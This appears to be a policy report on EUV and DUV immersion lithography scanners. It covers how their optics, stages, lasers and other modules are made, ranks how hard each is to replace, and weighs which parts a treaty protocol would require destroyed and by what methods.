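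ZEISS had delivered more than 180 sets of standard EUV optics by June 2022 (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics*, 2022) and more than 280 two years later (Kaumanns and colleagues), or about 50 sets a year. To supply the 85 standard scanners that ASML plans for 2027, ZEISS would have to deliver optics about 70% faster than it did over those two years.

ASML's reported EUV sales from 2018 to the end of 2024 add up to only about 250 machines, fewer than the optics sets it had received by June of that year. Machines sold before 2018 and machines still in assembly may explain the whole difference, but some of it could be spare sets, so inspectors drawing up an inventory would want ZEISS's delivery records as well as ASML's sales figures.

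### How ZEISS makes a mirror

ZEISS first grinds a mirror block roughly to shape, and robots polish it under computer control. Ion beam figuring then uses a beam of charged atoms to remove tiny amounts of material from the places that are still too high. Engineers measure the surface with an interferometer, which compares light reflected from the mirror with a reference beam and turns any mismatch into a height map. They use the map to decide where to remove material next. Kaiser (2019) describes this as a cycle of multiple loops, and it ends only when the measured error is small enough.

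Measuring the mirrors is about as difficult as polishing them, since a manufacturer can correct only the errors its instruments detect. *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2018) puts the repeatability of ZEISS's measurements at about 10 picometres (0.01 nanometres). For the high-NA mirrors, which weigh several hundred kilograms, ZEISS had to develop a new measuring machine with ASML. Air currents and vibration would spoil the result, so the mirror sits in a vacuum chamber five metres by ten. The machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs about 150 tons, and ZEISS calls it the most complex one it has built. A competitor would need a similar machine to measure the errors in its own mirrors.

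ZEISS then coats the surface with more than 100 alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum. A single boundary between the two materials reflects very little EUV light. The layers work together because their spacing follows Bragg's law:

mλ = 2d sin α

Here d is the thickness of one silicon-molybdenum pair, α is the angle between the light and the surface, and m is a whole number, in this case 1. For 13.5-nanometre light arriving almost perpendicular to the surface, d is about 7 nanometres. At that thickness, the weak reflections from all the boundaries add together. If the pairs are 1% too thick, the mirror reflects best at a wavelength 1% too long, and it no longer matches the other mirrors.

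Such losses compound from mirror to mirror. The projection optics of a standard EUV scanner have six mirrors. If each reflects 70% of the light, about 12% gets through. At 65% each, only about 7.5% does, a drop of more than a third.

After coating, technicians glue the mirror into a mount, test how it behaves when it moves, clean it and check for leaks. They then align it with the other mirrors in a frame full of sensors, as Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues (2021) describe. ZEISS has tested some of these assemblies with aluminium dummies in place of the mirrors, so inspectors may encounter a frame that looks complete from outside but contains no working optics.

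Peter Kürz, who runs the high-NA programme at ZEISS, said in about 2020 that making one of the latest mirrors took more than a year (interview in World of Photonics, *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*). ZEISS's current description is vaguer and refers to months of machining. The longer figure may include coating, measurement and waiting between steps, or ZEISS may have become faster. Kürz also said that the first prototype optics, which ZEISS began developing in 1999, took more than six years to build.

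### Why small errors matter so much

When light reflects from a bump of height h, its path becomes shorter by 2h. A common rule in optics, the Maréchal criterion, treats an image as nearly perfect if the typical (root-mean-square) error in the light's path stays below one fourteenth of a wavelength. For EUV light, that is just under 1 nanometre for all the mirrors together. If N mirrors have independent errors of typical height σ, the combined path error is:

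W = 2σ√N

With six mirrors, σ has to stay below about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Chipmakers need a better image than this rule guarantees, and Kaumanns and colleagues report controlling the surface to less than 0.1 nanometres. A mirror that sagged or warped by one nanometre would look perfect to an inspector but be useless for lithography.

Finer roughness causes a different problem. It scatters light into areas that should stay dark, which chipmakers call flare. The share of light that a slightly rough mirror scatters is approximately:

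(4πσ/λ)²

Migura gives the roughness of a finished mirror as about 50 picometres, and Wischmeier and colleagues measured between 47 and 61 on high-NA mirrors. The formula gives a loss per mirror of 0.2% at 50 picometres and about 20% at 500 picometres. A few seconds of sandpapering or careless wiping could therefore undo months of polishing.

A single scratch is harder to judge. Judging from general optics rather than any published test on an EUV mirror, its effect would depend on where the mirror sits in the light path. On some mirrors, light for every point of the image comes from nearly the whole surface, so a narrow scratch would block very little light and mostly add haze. On others, each point uses only a small patch, and the same scratch could leave a faint streak in every exposure. A commercial chipmaker would accept neither fault, but a government that badly wanted AI chips might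 keep using the scanner despite the extra defects.

Shallow damage might also be repairable. The coating is only about 350 nanometres thick, and a skilled maker might be able to strip it off and apply a new one. Most of the work goes into making the polished body underneath. Damage that breaks or deforms the body is much more certain to be permanent, which matters when choosing which parts to destroy.

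### Wafer stage, sensors and software

The wafer stage carries the wafer beneath the projection optics. It accelerates at up to three times the acceleration of gravity and must keep the wafer in position to about a nanometre. The wafer rests on a glass plate called a clamp, which holds it steady while the light heats it. ASML builds the stage in Veldhoven. For the high-NA machine, it redesigned the connection between stage and clamp so that the scanner could resume operation sooner after a swap. Factories evidently replace at least one of these parts from time to time.

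Only ASML makes wafer stages for EUV scanners. But Nikon sells immersion scanners, which need stages of similar speed and precision, so it already has the basic skill. Its stages do not have to work in a vacuum, and adapting them to do so would take some years, though how many is a guess.

Sensors measure the focus and the positions of the stages and of alignment marks that earlier steps left on the wafer, and software then calculates the corrections. By ASML's specification, two NXE:3800E scanners can print successive layers of the same chip with an error of 0.9 nanometres or less. ASML says its lithography machines could not print the features of advanced chips without its control software.

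Software is the only part of a scanner that destruction cannot permanently remove, since the owner may have a copy elsewhere. A copy is less useful without the right hardware. Even with both, a rebuilt machine would need to be recalibrated, because its settings depend on its particular mirrors, stages and sensors.

Electronics become harder to replace as they age. ASML has spent about ten years keeping its PAS 5500 machines from the 1990s running, and one of the main problems is that suppliers have stopped making or supporting old electronic components. The engineers who understood these components are also retiring. ASML has responded by recovering documentation, reverse-engineering old designs and building replacement electronics. So a state that lost ASML's support would have trouble with electronics in the long run, but a capable team can recreate them.

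### Parts that wear out and parts that should last

Tin is a consumable, and collectors wear out on a known schedule. Droplet generators have also needed frequent maintenance. Factories and service centres must keep replacements for these items nearby, or their scanners would stand idle. Wafer clamps probably also belong in this group, although no replacement interval is public.

The illuminator and the projection optics should last much longer. They degrade mainly through oxidation and carbon deposits. ZEISS puts protective coatings on the mirrors to prevent oxidation, and a high vacuum limits carbon deposits. ZEISS and ASML have also developed a way to clean the mirrors inside the machine. Owners appear to maintain and upgrade the frames, stages and most of the drive laser for as long as they keep the scanner.

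It is still uncertain how long EUV mirrors last. Some ASML machines are still in use after 30 years, but they use other wavelengths. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV only in 2018, so few EUV projection mirrors have been in heavy use for more than eight years. The high-NA design lets technicians swap individual projection mirrors, which may be a precaution against early failures. It also gives ZEISS or ASML a reason to hold spare mirrors, and the number of spares is not public.

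### Ranking the parts

Most of these differences would shrink if ASML cooperated. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML until recently needed about 22 weeks to build and test an EUV scanner and is trying to cut that to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Customers still wait more than a year between order and delivery. A high-NA mirror that needs a year of work therefore has to be well under way before ASML starts assembling the scanner.

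Replacement is harder for a state that has lost a part and cannot buy another from ASML or its suppliers, because it must find a spare or make its own. The ranking below is for that case. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, not the result of a published comparison.

| Rank | Part | Main reason | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Projection optics | One maker, slow production, and measuring machines that hardly anyone could build | Strong for high-NA, weaker for standard mirrors |
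| 2 | Illuminator | Same maker and similar mirrors, but it does not form the image | Moderate, with no separate production time |
| 3 | Source vessel and droplet generator | Took many years to develop; ASML is the only commercial maker | Good on development, thin on production |
| 4 | Mask stage and wafer stage | ASML is the only maker for EUV, though Nikon has related skills | Thin |
| 5 | Drive laser | One maker, but a familiar technology | Good, though the ten-week figure dates from 2019 |
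| 6 | Sensors and control electronics | Need exact calibration, but engineers can redesign them | Thin, and mostly from older scanners |
| 7 | Collector | Factories replace it regularly, so spares exist | Good on replacement, thin on manufacture |
| 8 | Mask handler and wafer handler | Robots with less demanding tolerances than the stages | Very thin |

The projection optics would be the hardest module to replace under almost any assumptions. The figure of more than a year per mirror applies to high-NA mirrors, which are about twice as large and ten times as heavy as the standard ones. ZEISS has to finish about 300 standard projection mirrors a year to deliver 50 sets of six, so it must work on many at once and may need less time for each. But a state starting without ZEISS's people and instruments would need time to develop the technology as well as to produce the mirrors, and ZEISS took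 decades to reach its current capability.

Ranks three to five are the most doubtful. A country with a strong laser industry but little experience of precision motion might find the stages harder than the source, and a country with the opposite strengths might find the source harder. The source comes third mainly because its development delayed EUV lithography for years, while stage designers could build on earlier scanners. That history may overstate the difficulty today, since a newcomer knows that tin plasma works and can read the patents.

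The collector ranks low in difficulty only because spares are available. If an agreement removed those too, a state would have to shape and coat its own large EUV mirror, although the collector needs much less accuracy than a projection mirror because it only gathers light. The collector would then rank somewhere near the source vessel, and any scanners the state had hidden would grow dim within a year or two.

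## The modules of a DUV immersion scanner and how hard each is to replace

Because 193-nanometre light passes through air and glass, a DUV immersion scanner needs no vacuum, and its projection optics consist mostly of lenses. The light comes directly from a laser instead of from tin plasma, as it does in an EUV scanner. Both Nikon and ASML sell DUV immersion scanners, so a state that has lost a part has more places to look for a replacement than it would with EUV.

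### Excimer laser

Inside the laser, an electrical discharge combines argon and fluorine into short-lived molecules that emit 193-nanometre light as they break up. The laser on ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di, a common immersion model, fires 6,000 pulses a second.

The light has to be almost exactly one wavelength. Glass bends each wavelength by a slightly different amount, so a lens made mostly of one type of glass cannot bring a wide range of wavelengths to the same focus. A line-narrowing module cuts the range to about 0.3 picometres, less than two millionths of the wavelength.

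Two companies make suitable lasers: Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton in Japan. Cymer qualified a new laser on ASML's NXT:2050i (Cymer 2020), and Gigaphoton obtained certification for a competing laser on the same scanner. Cymer also sells to ASML's competitors. Nikon's *Light Source Innovations to Enhance Fab Productivity and Lower Cost of Ownership* (2009) describes a Cymer laser on a Nikon immersion scanner.

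Parts of the laser wear out quickly. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* (2018) treats the discharge chamber, with a life of 70 billion pulses, and the line-narrowing module, with a life of 110 billion, as consumables. A laser that fires a third of the time produces about 63 billion pulses a year, so the chamber would last a little over a year and the line-narrowing module less than two. That fits Cymer's figure of about one year between scheduled maintenance.

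Factories therefore need a steady supply of chambers, and there must be many spares. A state cut off from both suppliers would run short within a year or two unless it had stockpiled chambers or could make its own. Excimer lasers are also used in eye surgery and display manufacturing, so the basic skill of making them is fairly widespread, although those lasers do not need such a narrow range of wavelengths.

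### Illuminator

Since 2009, ZEISS has equipped the illuminators of its immersion systems with an array of tiny movable mirrors, called FlexRay, that can produce almost any pattern of illumination on demand. According to ZEISS's *Shorter, finer, more precise*, it develops a specific illuminator for each type of projection optics. An owner therefore could not count on using one from a different type of scanner as a replacement. ZEISS supplies ASML, and Nikon has its own optics business. Neither ZEISS nor Nikon has published a service life for its illuminators.

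### Lens materials

The projection lens of a top immersion scanner is more than 1.2 metres tall, weighs over a tonne and contains dozens of elements, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. ZEISS has made the optics for all of ASML's lithography systems since the late 1980s. Nikon designs its own lenses and makes its own glass.

Liberman, Rothschild and colleagues (1998), in *Testing of Optical Materials for 193-nm Applications*, concluded that only fused silica, a very pure glass, and calcium fluoride crystals were practical optical materials for 193-nm light. Quartz and magnesium fluoride also transmit this light well, but they split it according to its polarization, which spoils the image.

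Most elements in the projection lens are fused silica. Calcium fluoride bends colours differently from silica, so designers add some to cancel part of the colour error, but large crystals are expensive and scarce. *Optical materials in DUV lithographic projection exposure systems*, by Anchutkin and Belsky, notes that the share of calcium fluoride in projection lenses has been falling. Designers can also use curved mirrors, which focus all colours alike. *A hyper-NA projection lens for ArF immersion exposure tool*, by Ikezawa, Ohmura and colleagues (2006), describes how Nikon reached a numerical aperture of 1.07 with lenses alone and studied a combination of lenses and mirrors for 1.3. ZEISS introduced its first combined system in 2005.

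The laser slowly damages the glass by breaking chemical bonds, which makes the glass absorb more light, and by changing its density, which alters how strongly it bends light. Liberman and colleagues exposed more than 100 samples of both materials to between one and five billion pulses each. The absorption added by the laser varied by up to 40 times between grades of fused silica. Many samples ended up absorbing so much that a lens with half a metre of glass would lose 20% of its light. A sample's initial clarity did not predict how well it would last, so a manufacturer has to build up long test records for each grade.

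*Assessing Damage for UV-Laser-Resistant Fused Silica* (Moll 2002) gives the expected life of a lithography machine's optics as about ten years, or 100 to 400 billion pulses. Moll's company, the glassmaker Corning, tested glass at 2,000 pulses a second, so 400 billion pulses would take more than six years. Corning used mathematical models to predict how the glass would hold up in later years. A newcomer would have to do similar work before it could promise customers a ten-year lens, but a government that needed scanners quickly could accept a lens that lasted two years.

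A modern scanner firing 63 billion pulses a year would pass Moll's figure of 400 billion in a little over six years. Since nearly all of ASML's older systems are still running, many immersion lenses have probably outlasted that figure, because of better glass, lighter use or both.

### Polishing and aligning the elements

ZEISS grinds, polishes and coats lens elements in much the same order as it does EUV mirrors, then mounts them in a precisely machined frame. Technicians or robots adjust the elements to within a fraction of a micrometre. The work still depends on experienced opticians, many of whom ZEISS trained.

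Lens surfaces can tolerate larger errors than EUV mirrors. A bump of height h on a lens surface changes the light's path by only (n − 1)h, instead of the 2h for a mirror. Here n is the refractive index, about 1.56 for fused silica at this wavelength. The combined path error for N surfaces therefore becomes:

W = (n − 1)σ√N

At the 193-nanometre wavelength of an immersion scanner, the Maréchal criterion allows a total root-mean-square wavefront error of about 14 nanometres. For a lens with 50 surfaces, ignoring its few mirrors, this limits the root-mean-square error of each surface to about 3.5 nanometres, compared with 0.2 for a six-mirror EUV system. Chipmakers need a much better image than the criterion requires, and ZEISS works to tenths of a nanometre. Still, a mediocre immersion lens might print something useful where equally rough EUV mirrors would print nothing.

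In a lens, light also passes through the glass. Across half a metre of glass, a difference in refractive index of 0.00000003 between two paths would use up the whole 14-nanometre allowance. A state that mastered polishing would therefore still be unable to make a good enough lens from ordinary optical glass.

### Immersion hood and wafer stages

The immersion hood sits just below the last lens element and holds a layer of water in place while the wafer moves underneath. It must supply and remove water continuously without leaving bubbles or droplets, which cause defects. The Dutch company AAE produces it for the NXT:2050i, according to Raaijmakers (2021), and Nikon uses its own nozzle design. The hood is small and contains no precision optics, so a good workshop with a sample to copy could probably make one, though it might need many attempts to reduce defects. The hood's service life is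 not public.

ASML's immersion scanners have two wafer stages that alternate between measurement and exposure. On the measurement side, sensors map a wafer's height and find its alignment marks. The stages then swap places, and the measured wafer moves under the lens. Sensors in the stage detect marks projected from the mask, so the scanner can calculate where the mask's image will fall relative to the wafer. The NXT:2050i can measure 55 marks on each wafer while processing 295 wafers an hour.

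Magnets hold the stages up and accelerate them at five times gravity or more. The machine checks their position about 20,000 times a second, to within about 60 picometres, according to ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics*. ASML's encoders sit on the stage and read grid plates, which are finely ruled surfaces fixed to a very stable metrology frame that also carries the projection lens. Nikon roughly reverses this arrangement, with the scale on the stage and the encoder above it, and uses a laser interferometer as a second measurement. The two makers' position-measuring parts are therefore not interchangeable.

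ASML developed the NXT:2050i's stage with VDL, a Dutch engineering company, and Kyocera, a Japanese ceramics maker. Berliner Glas, a German optics firm that ASML bought in 2020, worked on the table that holds the wafer. ASML's factory in Wilton makes the mask stage. Raaijmakers does not name a supplier for the grid plates, which may be among the hardest stage parts to copy. Wafer tables wear, and ASML has repeatedly redesigned them to last longer. Nothing rubs against the grid plates, so they should last for the life of the machine.

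### Control software and fitting a used lens

ASML designs most of its control hardware and software itself, according to Control Design's *Taking Control to the Extreme*. Besides moving the stages, the software corrects errors in the image. For example, the thin film that protects a mask from dust bends in the air as the mask moves, which shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nanometre. The software predicts the bending and removes most of the error. The owner of an existing scanner already has such software, but someone building a new scanner would need to write it.

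The software also has to match the individual lens. Every scanner distorts the pattern slightly in its own way, which Middleton (2023) calls a "distortion fingerprint" in *Overachieving with overlay control*. Small actuators correct the distortion by shifting and tilting the lens elements. In one test of ASML's newest adjustment system, the mismatch between two layers fell from about 0.65 to 0.3 nanometres.

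Moving a lens to another scanner would therefore take a long time. The scanner measures the mask's position relative to the lens and the wafer's position relative to the grid plates. The frame links these two measurements, and a new lens changes the relationship between them. The team would have to align the lens with the frame and the illuminator, print test wafers, measure the errors, calculate corrections and repeat. It would also have to match the scanner to the others in the factory, because different machines often print different layers of the same chip. Neither ASML nor Nikon has published how long this takes, but a reasonable guess is weeks for the maker's own engineers and months for anyone else.

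A metrology frame from one scanner model may not fit another, but this is weak protection against reuse by anyone with a good machine shop and the drawings. *The House of Re-use* (Calon, Platz and Quesada Ortega, 2023) describes frames that customers returned to ASML for upgrades and that were incompatible with both earlier and later models. ASML would have had to scrap 13 tons of them a year, but its engineers found that they could machine extra features into the frames to fit several models. Machining all these features at once was cheaper than making a frame for one model only.

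### What different models have in common

ASML's recent immersion scanners all have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their basic resolution is the same. They differ mainly in speed and in overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another. Overlay matters most in multiple patterning. The figures below come from Raaijmakers and from the makers' product pages, including ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* and Nikon's *NSR-S636E*.

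| Model | Overlay on one machine | Overlay between machines | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASML NXT:1950i | 3 nm | Not given | Earliest model compared here |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | Flatter wafer table, better calibration |
| ASML NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | Not given | New alignment and height sensors |
| ASML NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | About 1.5 nm | Stiffer stage, new hood, revised lens |
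| ASML NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | Finer lens adjustment |
| Nikon NSR-S636E | Not given | 2.1 nm | More measurement before exposure |

The makers may not measure overlay in exactly the same way. ASML designed the NXT:2000i so that owners of earlier models could upgrade to it. Parts from a retired scanner could therefore improve an older one as well as repair it. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that grey-market suppliers are already upgrading some older DUV machines in China.

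Dry scanners, which have air instead of water below the lens, share some of this hardware. ASML builds the dry NXT:870 on the same NXT platform as its immersion models, according to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*. ASML has not published a list of common parts, but they probably include the wafer handlers, much of the stage and its measuring system, and a large part of the software. Dry scanners that also use 193-nanometre light need a similar laser. The lens and hood are different, and so is the illuminator if ZEISS follows its usual practice. These differences would complicate turning an immersion scanner into a dry one. A state that retired its immersion scanners but kept its dry NXT machines would probably have a legitimate reason to keep buying stage parts.

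### Ranking the parts

The ranking below, like the one for EUV, is a judgement about a state that cannot buy from ASML, Nikon or their suppliers.

| Rank | Part | Main reason | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Projection lens | Two makers at this level; needs special glass and long experience | Good on materials, thin on production time |
| 2 | Wafer stages, grid plates and metrology frame | Extreme accuracy at high speed; older versions perform much worse | Good on performance, thin on manufacture |
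| 3 | Illuminator | Specialized optics designed for a particular lens | Moderate |
| 4 | Sensors, control electronics and software | Need years of development, but owners already have copies of the software | Thin |
| 5 | Mask stage | Similar to the wafer stage, with fewer functions | Thin |
| 6 | Excimer laser | Two interchangeable suppliers and many spares, but regular replacement needed | Good |
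| 7 | Immersion hood | Small mechanical part | Thin |
| 8 | Wafer and mask handlers | Robots with less demanding tolerances | Very thin |

The optics rank first for both EUV and immersion scanners, but by a smaller margin for immersion scanners, because Nikon makes immersion lenses with the same numerical aperture as ZEISS's. The light source ranks lower than it does for EUV because an immersion scanner has no equivalent of the tin-plasma vessel, and because Cymer and Gigaphoton lasers can replace each other. Immersion scanners are also far more numerous than EUV scanners, and some are sold second-hand. CAE Online's *Used NIKON NSR S610C #9207261 for sale*, for example, offers a Nikon immersion scanner built in 2007. A state with access to that market could replace all of these parts more easily than the ranking suggests.

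### Whether the lens or the stage is harder

For a state without a lithography industry, the lens is probably harder to replace than the stages. The state would have to learn to make the glass, polish dozens of elements and align them, and a failure at any of these steps would ruin the lens. Stages also take great skill to build, but they rely on motors, ceramics, sensors and control engineering, which many countries already have.

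For an established optics company, the stages and position measurement may be harder to replace than the lens. Nikon's current scanner matches ASML's in numerical aperture, but its overlay error is larger, at 2.1 nanometres compared with 1.3. Stages and position measurement probably account for much of that gap, although lens correction and software also affect overlay.

The stage may also be the harder part to replace for an owner who strips old scanners for spares. The Nikon machine from 2007 has a numerical aperture of 1.30, close to today's 1.35, but its overlay is 6.5 nanometres, about three times worse than the current model's. An old lens in good condition can still form nearly as fine an image as a new one, but an old stage would place the layers too inaccurately for the multiple patterning that advanced chips require. A state with a warehouse of early immersion scanners may therefore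 have plenty of usable lenses but lack stages that are accurate enough.

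## Which parts to destroy and how to destroy them

A scanner protocol would have to list the parts an owner must present and destroy. The rankings above are a start, but they measure only how hard each part is to replace. A highly ranked part may be a bad choice if inspectors cannot recognise it or tell whether it still works.

### Five tests for a listed part

Armed forces face a similar choice when they scrap their own equipment. Under the U.S. Army's *TM 1-1500-328-23*, an aviation maintenance manual, mechanics ruin a condemned part at its "key points". These are alignment points and attaching fittings that nobody could repair, replace or improvise, and that the larger assembly needs in order to work. Adapting that idea to scanners and foreign inspectors suggests five tests, which are an inference and do not come from any treaty:

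1. The scanner cannot print advanced chips without the part.
2. Replacing the part takes at least as long as ASML needs to build a scanner.
3. Nothing else will do the job, such as another maker's part or one from an older model.
4. An inspector can recognise the part and match it to a particular machine.
5. A crew can ruin the part with ordinary tools, and an inspector can see the result without special instruments.

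| Part | Essential | Slow to replace | Hard to substitute | Identifiable | Simple, visible ruin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV projection mirrors | Yes | Yes | Yes | With care, since dummies exist | Yes |
| Immersion projection lens | Yes | Probably | Partly | Yes | Yes, once opened |
| Illuminator | Yes | Probably | Yes for EUV, partly for immersion | Yes | Mostly |
| Wafer stages and their measuring parts | Yes | Probably | Yes, at the accuracy advanced chips need | Yes | Yes for glass parts, less so for motors |
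| Metrology frame | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| EUV source vessel | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV collector | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EUV drive laser | Yes | Weeks | Partly | Yes | No, too many separate units |
| Excimer laser | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Sensors, electronics and software | Yes | Varies | Partly | Poorly | No |

Nearly everything in a scanner is essential, so the first test rules out very little. The second rules out more, including the EUV collector, which passes every other test. Kaiser reported that technicians could swap a collector in under eight hours on ASML's 2019 model, so if the owner had a spare, destroying the collector would stop the scanner for about a day.

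The measuring parts are better targets than their size suggests. In an immersion scanner, these are mainly the grid plates. EUV scanners have mirror blocks, which ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age* describes as rigid carriers that keep the mask and wafer exactly aligned. Both are probably brittle enough for a crew to break in minutes, and without them the scanner cannot measure the position of its stages.

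### Optics alone, a short list, or everything

American military scrapyards already use two standards of destruction. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) sorts equipment by code, which determines whether crews destroy only an item's key points or the whole item, preferably down to scrap. For laser and imaging equipment in the stricter class, crews must completely destroy every lens and optical component. A scanner agreement could adopt either standard, or a narrower rule that covers only the optics.

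Destroying only the optics would be the cheapest option. ZEISS says the projection optics of a standard EUV scanner weigh 2 tons and the illuminator 1.5 tons, so crews would have to break up about 1,200 tons of optics for 350 scanners. The complete machines would weigh at least 35,000 tons, assuming each weighs at least 100 tons with its laser. Owners could sell or reuse the stages, lasers and source vessels, and inspectors would learn little about those parts.

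If the rule requires destroying a scanner's optics but not its stages, a state with one hidden set of optics could turn a stripped machine back into a working scanner. That risk may be tolerable for EUV scanners because their optics are so hard to obtain. It is much worse for immersion scanners, because an owner could fit lenses from old machines to the intact modern stages.

The protocol could also require the destruction of a short list of other parts that are hard to obtain. For an EUV scanner, the list could include the projection optics, illuminator, wafer stages and source vessel. For an immersion scanner, it could include the lens, the wafer stages with their grid plates, and the metrology frame. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of secretly obtaining each of the four EUV parts. If the chances are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of obtaining all four (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). In practice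 they are not independent, because a state that hides a whole scanner gets all four at once. The list still helps against a state that has to collect spares one by one.

Owners would keep the drive laser, the handlers, the pumps and most of the electronics. However, inspectors would have to examine more of the machine, and the parties would have to agree on a list of parts to destroy. They would probably argue over it as the CFE negotiators argued over aircraft wings.

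Destroying everything, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, avoids that argument. Inspectors would not need to know which parts matter, and no part of a retired scanner could end up in another. But the crews would have far more material to process, much of it contaminated. Factories with permitted scanners would also have to buy new parts instead of salvaged ones, when ASML already cannot meet demand. Owners who had to pay for all this would press for looser rules, as Ukraine and Russia did over tanks.

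None of the three rules is clearly better for protecting secrets. Even the narrowest rule requires someone to open the projection optics, one of the most secret modules in the machine, to prove that the right mirrors are inside. If crews destroyed everything, they could crush modules unopened and show inspectors only the rubble, which would protect ASML's designs but also hide any dummies.

The short list looks like the best general choice. A state that already has many EUV scanners and little prospect of getting more optics might reasonably settle for destroying the optics alone. Destroying everything makes more sense for a small number of machines in a country that the other parties deeply distrust.

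### Damage that a good workshop could undo

Aviation regulators have long had trouble with scrapped parts coming back into use. *Disposition of Unsalvageable Aircraft Parts and Materials*, a 1994 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that such parts had reappeared for sale and in working inventories. The FAA listed hammer marks, small drilled holes and sawing a part in two among the methods that often fail. Skilled workers had rejoined sawn halves so well that the repair was hard to detect. The FAA preferred methods such as melting, grinding, and sawing into many small pieces. *GM1 M.A.504 Segregation of components*, guidance from the British regulator, the CAA, has almost the same list.

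A scanner's EUV mirrors reflect almost nothing without their coating, but removing it is among the easiest kinds of damage to reverse. *Recovery of Mo/Si multilayer coated optical substrates*, a 1990s University of California patent by Baker, Vernon and Stearns, describes how to strip the silicon and molybdenum layers so that the mirror can be coated again. A fluorine-based gas removes the thin oxide on top, and a chlorine-based gas then removes the layers below. The whole coating came off in 25 minutes. Test mirrors that spent less than 50 minutes in the chlorine step recovered more than 95% of their reflectance once recoated.

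Even after 200 minutes of stripping, eight times as long as necessary, the mirrors recovered more than 80% of their original reflectivity. If all six projection mirrors in a standard EUV scanner reflected 80% of the normal amount, about a quarter of the usual light would reach the wafer (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and scattered light would blur the pattern. No commercial chipmaker would want that scanner, but a government might accept it, since a machine rated at 220 wafers an hour could still print about 60.

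These tests are weaker evidence about a mirror's shape. The test mirrors were 25 millimetres across, and the researchers could measure their shape only to within 3 nanometres. A projection mirror has to be accurate to about 0.2 nanometres or better, so stripping could have ruined the shape without the researchers detecting it.

Later work makes recovery of large mirrors more plausible. *Recovery of Multilayer-Coated Zerodur and ULE Optics for Extreme-Ultraviolet Lithography* (2001) reports that chlorine etching allowed a particularly wide margin for error on ULE, a glass that barely expands when heated. That margin is useful for large, curved mirrors. In *LPP collector mirrors*, Feigl, Perske and colleagues (2013) stripped and recoated an entire collector mirror, more than 66 centimetres across. Its average reflectance was 39.8% with the first coating and 43.8% with the new one. However,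 a collector needs much less accuracy than a projection mirror.

Tin contamination is also reversible. In *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018), researchers cooled mirrors that had tin drops on them and added seed crystals of grey tin, a brittle form of the metal. The drops then turned into grey tin, which is easier to remove. Coating a mirror in tin therefore would not count as destroying it.

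A good workshop can also correct small errors in shape. *X-ray mirror figure correction using differential deposition* (2025) describes adding material to the low areas of a silicon mirror, which reduced the typical error along a 280-millimetre line from 5.52 nanometres to 0.20. An EUV projection mirror is harder to correct because its whole curved surface has to be accurate, but ZEISS already corrects such surfaces with ion beams. So if someone sanded a mirror lightly or warped it by a few nanometres, it could go back into the ordinary production cycle without a new body.

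To polish out a gouge 5 millimetres deep, a workshop would have to take 5 millimetres off the mirror's whole surface and then shape it again. This would save little more than the cost of new glass. Lens elements are harder to repair because polishing also makes them thinner, and the makers would have to compensate for that elsewhere in the lens.

The protocol should require damage that ZEISS itself could not repair. A state without ZEISS's instruments might be unable to repair even a lightly sanded mirror, but the parties cannot be sure who will help that state in ten years' time. For glass, that means breaking the body into pieces. Inspectors should not accept a central hole as proof of destruction, because a working mirror can have one. Kaumanns and colleagues describe high-NA optics in which the centre of the beam is blocked by design and light passes through openings in the last two mirrors.

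### Breaking glass and cutting metal

Crews could break EUV mirrors in an enclosed hydraulic press. Heating the mirrors and quenching them in water, which would shatter ordinary glass, is a poor method because manufacturers choose mirror materials that hardly expand when heated. Heat alone might damage only the coating. Some collector coatings can withstand 600°C, according to Feigl and colleagues. Crews have to break every projection mirror because technicians can swap high-NA mirrors one at a time.

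An immersion lens needs more preparation because its metal barrel protects the glass. A blow that dents the barrel might crack only a few of the dozens of elements. The crew could saw the barrel into slices, cutting through the elements rather than the joints between their mounts, and then crush each slice in a press. If removing the lens from the scanner is too expensive, they could reach it through the scanner's side. The American guidance similarly lets crews cut a hole in a jet engine's housing to reach the turbine wheel.

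Frames and stage bodies are metal or ceramic, and the FAA's warning about rejoined halves applies directly to the metal ones. The crew should first cut out the places where other modules attach. On a metrology frame, these include the mounts for the lens and the grid plates, which are also where the machining has to be most accurate. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* has a similar rule for attack helicopters. Owners who choose to cut up a helicopter, instead of crushing it or blowing it up, must sever, fuse or deform at least two of the mounts that hold the transmission.

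The width of the cut matters too. For several weapon parts, the American guidance requires a cutting torch that removes at least half an inch (13 millimetres) of metal. Welding the two sides of such a cut together would leave the part at least 13 millimetres too short. The repairer would have to insert new metal and machine the frame again, which is possible but takes more work than closing a thin saw cut.

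Stages also have motors and magnets, which matter less because other manufacturers can supply comparable ones. The crew should break the grid plates or mirror blocks and cut up the stage body. In the source vessel, they should cut through the mounts that position the collector and droplet generator, because these mounts determine where the tin, laser and light meet.

### Tin, gases and other hazards

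Much of a scanner can be hazardous to cut open. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, acknowledges in its *Environmental, Health and Safety Guideline for Manufacturing Equipment Decontamination* that complete decontamination is often impossible without destroying the equipment. When hazards remain, the owner should identify them for whoever takes over the equipment, which in a treaty procedure would include the inspectors.

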